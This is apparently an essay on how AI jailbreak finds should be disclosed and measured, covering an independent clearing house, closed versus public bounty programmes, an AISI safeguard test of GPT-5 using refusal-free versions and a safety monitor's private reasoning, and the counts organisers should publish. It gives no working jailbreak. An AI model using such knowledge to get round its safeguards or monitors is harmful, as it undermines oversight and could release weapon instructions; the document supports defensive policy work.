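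Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more openness about the jailbreaks people find. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but the NDAs don't clearly allow the finder to warn the other companies. The two propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and then let the finder publish a general account. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the center, though developers don't have to respond.

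One argument for closed programmes is that some finds stay dangerous after the fix. Once a company patches a software flaw, its details lose most of their value to attackers. But if a jailbreak has produced usable instructions for a weapon, blocking the jailbreak doesn't erase the instructions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones. That may be right, but the lasting danger of weapon instructions would also justify some of the secrecy, though not forbidding people to say that they found something.

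Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each claim may be true of different jailbreaks. If repairs are slow, though, the developer has more reason to learn about the problem early and less reason to let the finder publish soon.

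Closed testing also allows access that no company would give the public. Burges Salmon describes how AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent using versions that refuse nothing and access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Public participants would have had to guess what the monitor was doing.

The case for open search probably gets weaker as models become more capable. A jailbroken weak model produces a bad answer that the organiser can throw away, but if a model could really help to build a weapon, each success leaves dangerous text on an entrant's computer. A short trial seems worth running before deciding, since the risk is modest if the organiser can stop it at the first sign of trouble. A permanent public programme would need a regular check on whether it still did more good than harm.

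### What organisers would have to publish

Outsiders can check a developer's claim without seeing a single jailbreak. They need counts:

- attempts and hours for each (anonymous) participant, not only the totals
- the number of distinct finds, including partial ones, by date and by version of the system
- how many of those finds only one person made, and only once, since estimates of what remains undiscovered depend on them
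- everything left out, such as rejected applicants, duplicates, out-of-scope reports and users whose attempts the organiser didn't count
- the grading threshold, and how often staff overruled a grade

Some programmes already publish part of this.

| Search | Effort | Finds | Exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan's 2026 agent contest | attempts per model, and the share made by the top 50 people | running total of successes; counts for 27 broad strategies | four trial scenarios; exact duplicates |
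| Anthropic's production-system bounty | total attempts and estimated total hours | number of high-risk finds, and hours spent on one | users the classifiers seldom blocked |
| Anthropic's claim about Fable 5 at its release | over 1,000 hours in total | no universal jailbreaks | none stated |
| OpenAI's four biology bounty announcements | none | none | none |
| DEF CON 2023 | number of people, conversations per task | accepted submissions; the conversations, without developers' names | |

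The number of finds made only once is the hardest count to get. The agent contest comes closest to providing it, but its 27 strategies are too broad for this purpose. Anthropic could probably produce a finer count from its own logs, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from the published number.

Without such figures, outsiders have to take the developer's word. Anthropic, for example, said that its production safeguards would have prevented its models' break-ins during testing. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withholds the logs.

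Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would publish the frequency and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them. That would be a big improvement, but these figures leave out how much effort went into looking for jailbreaks. A model that hardly anyone had tried to break would have an excellent record, so the clearing house should also ask developers for the number of failed attempts and the hours spent on them.
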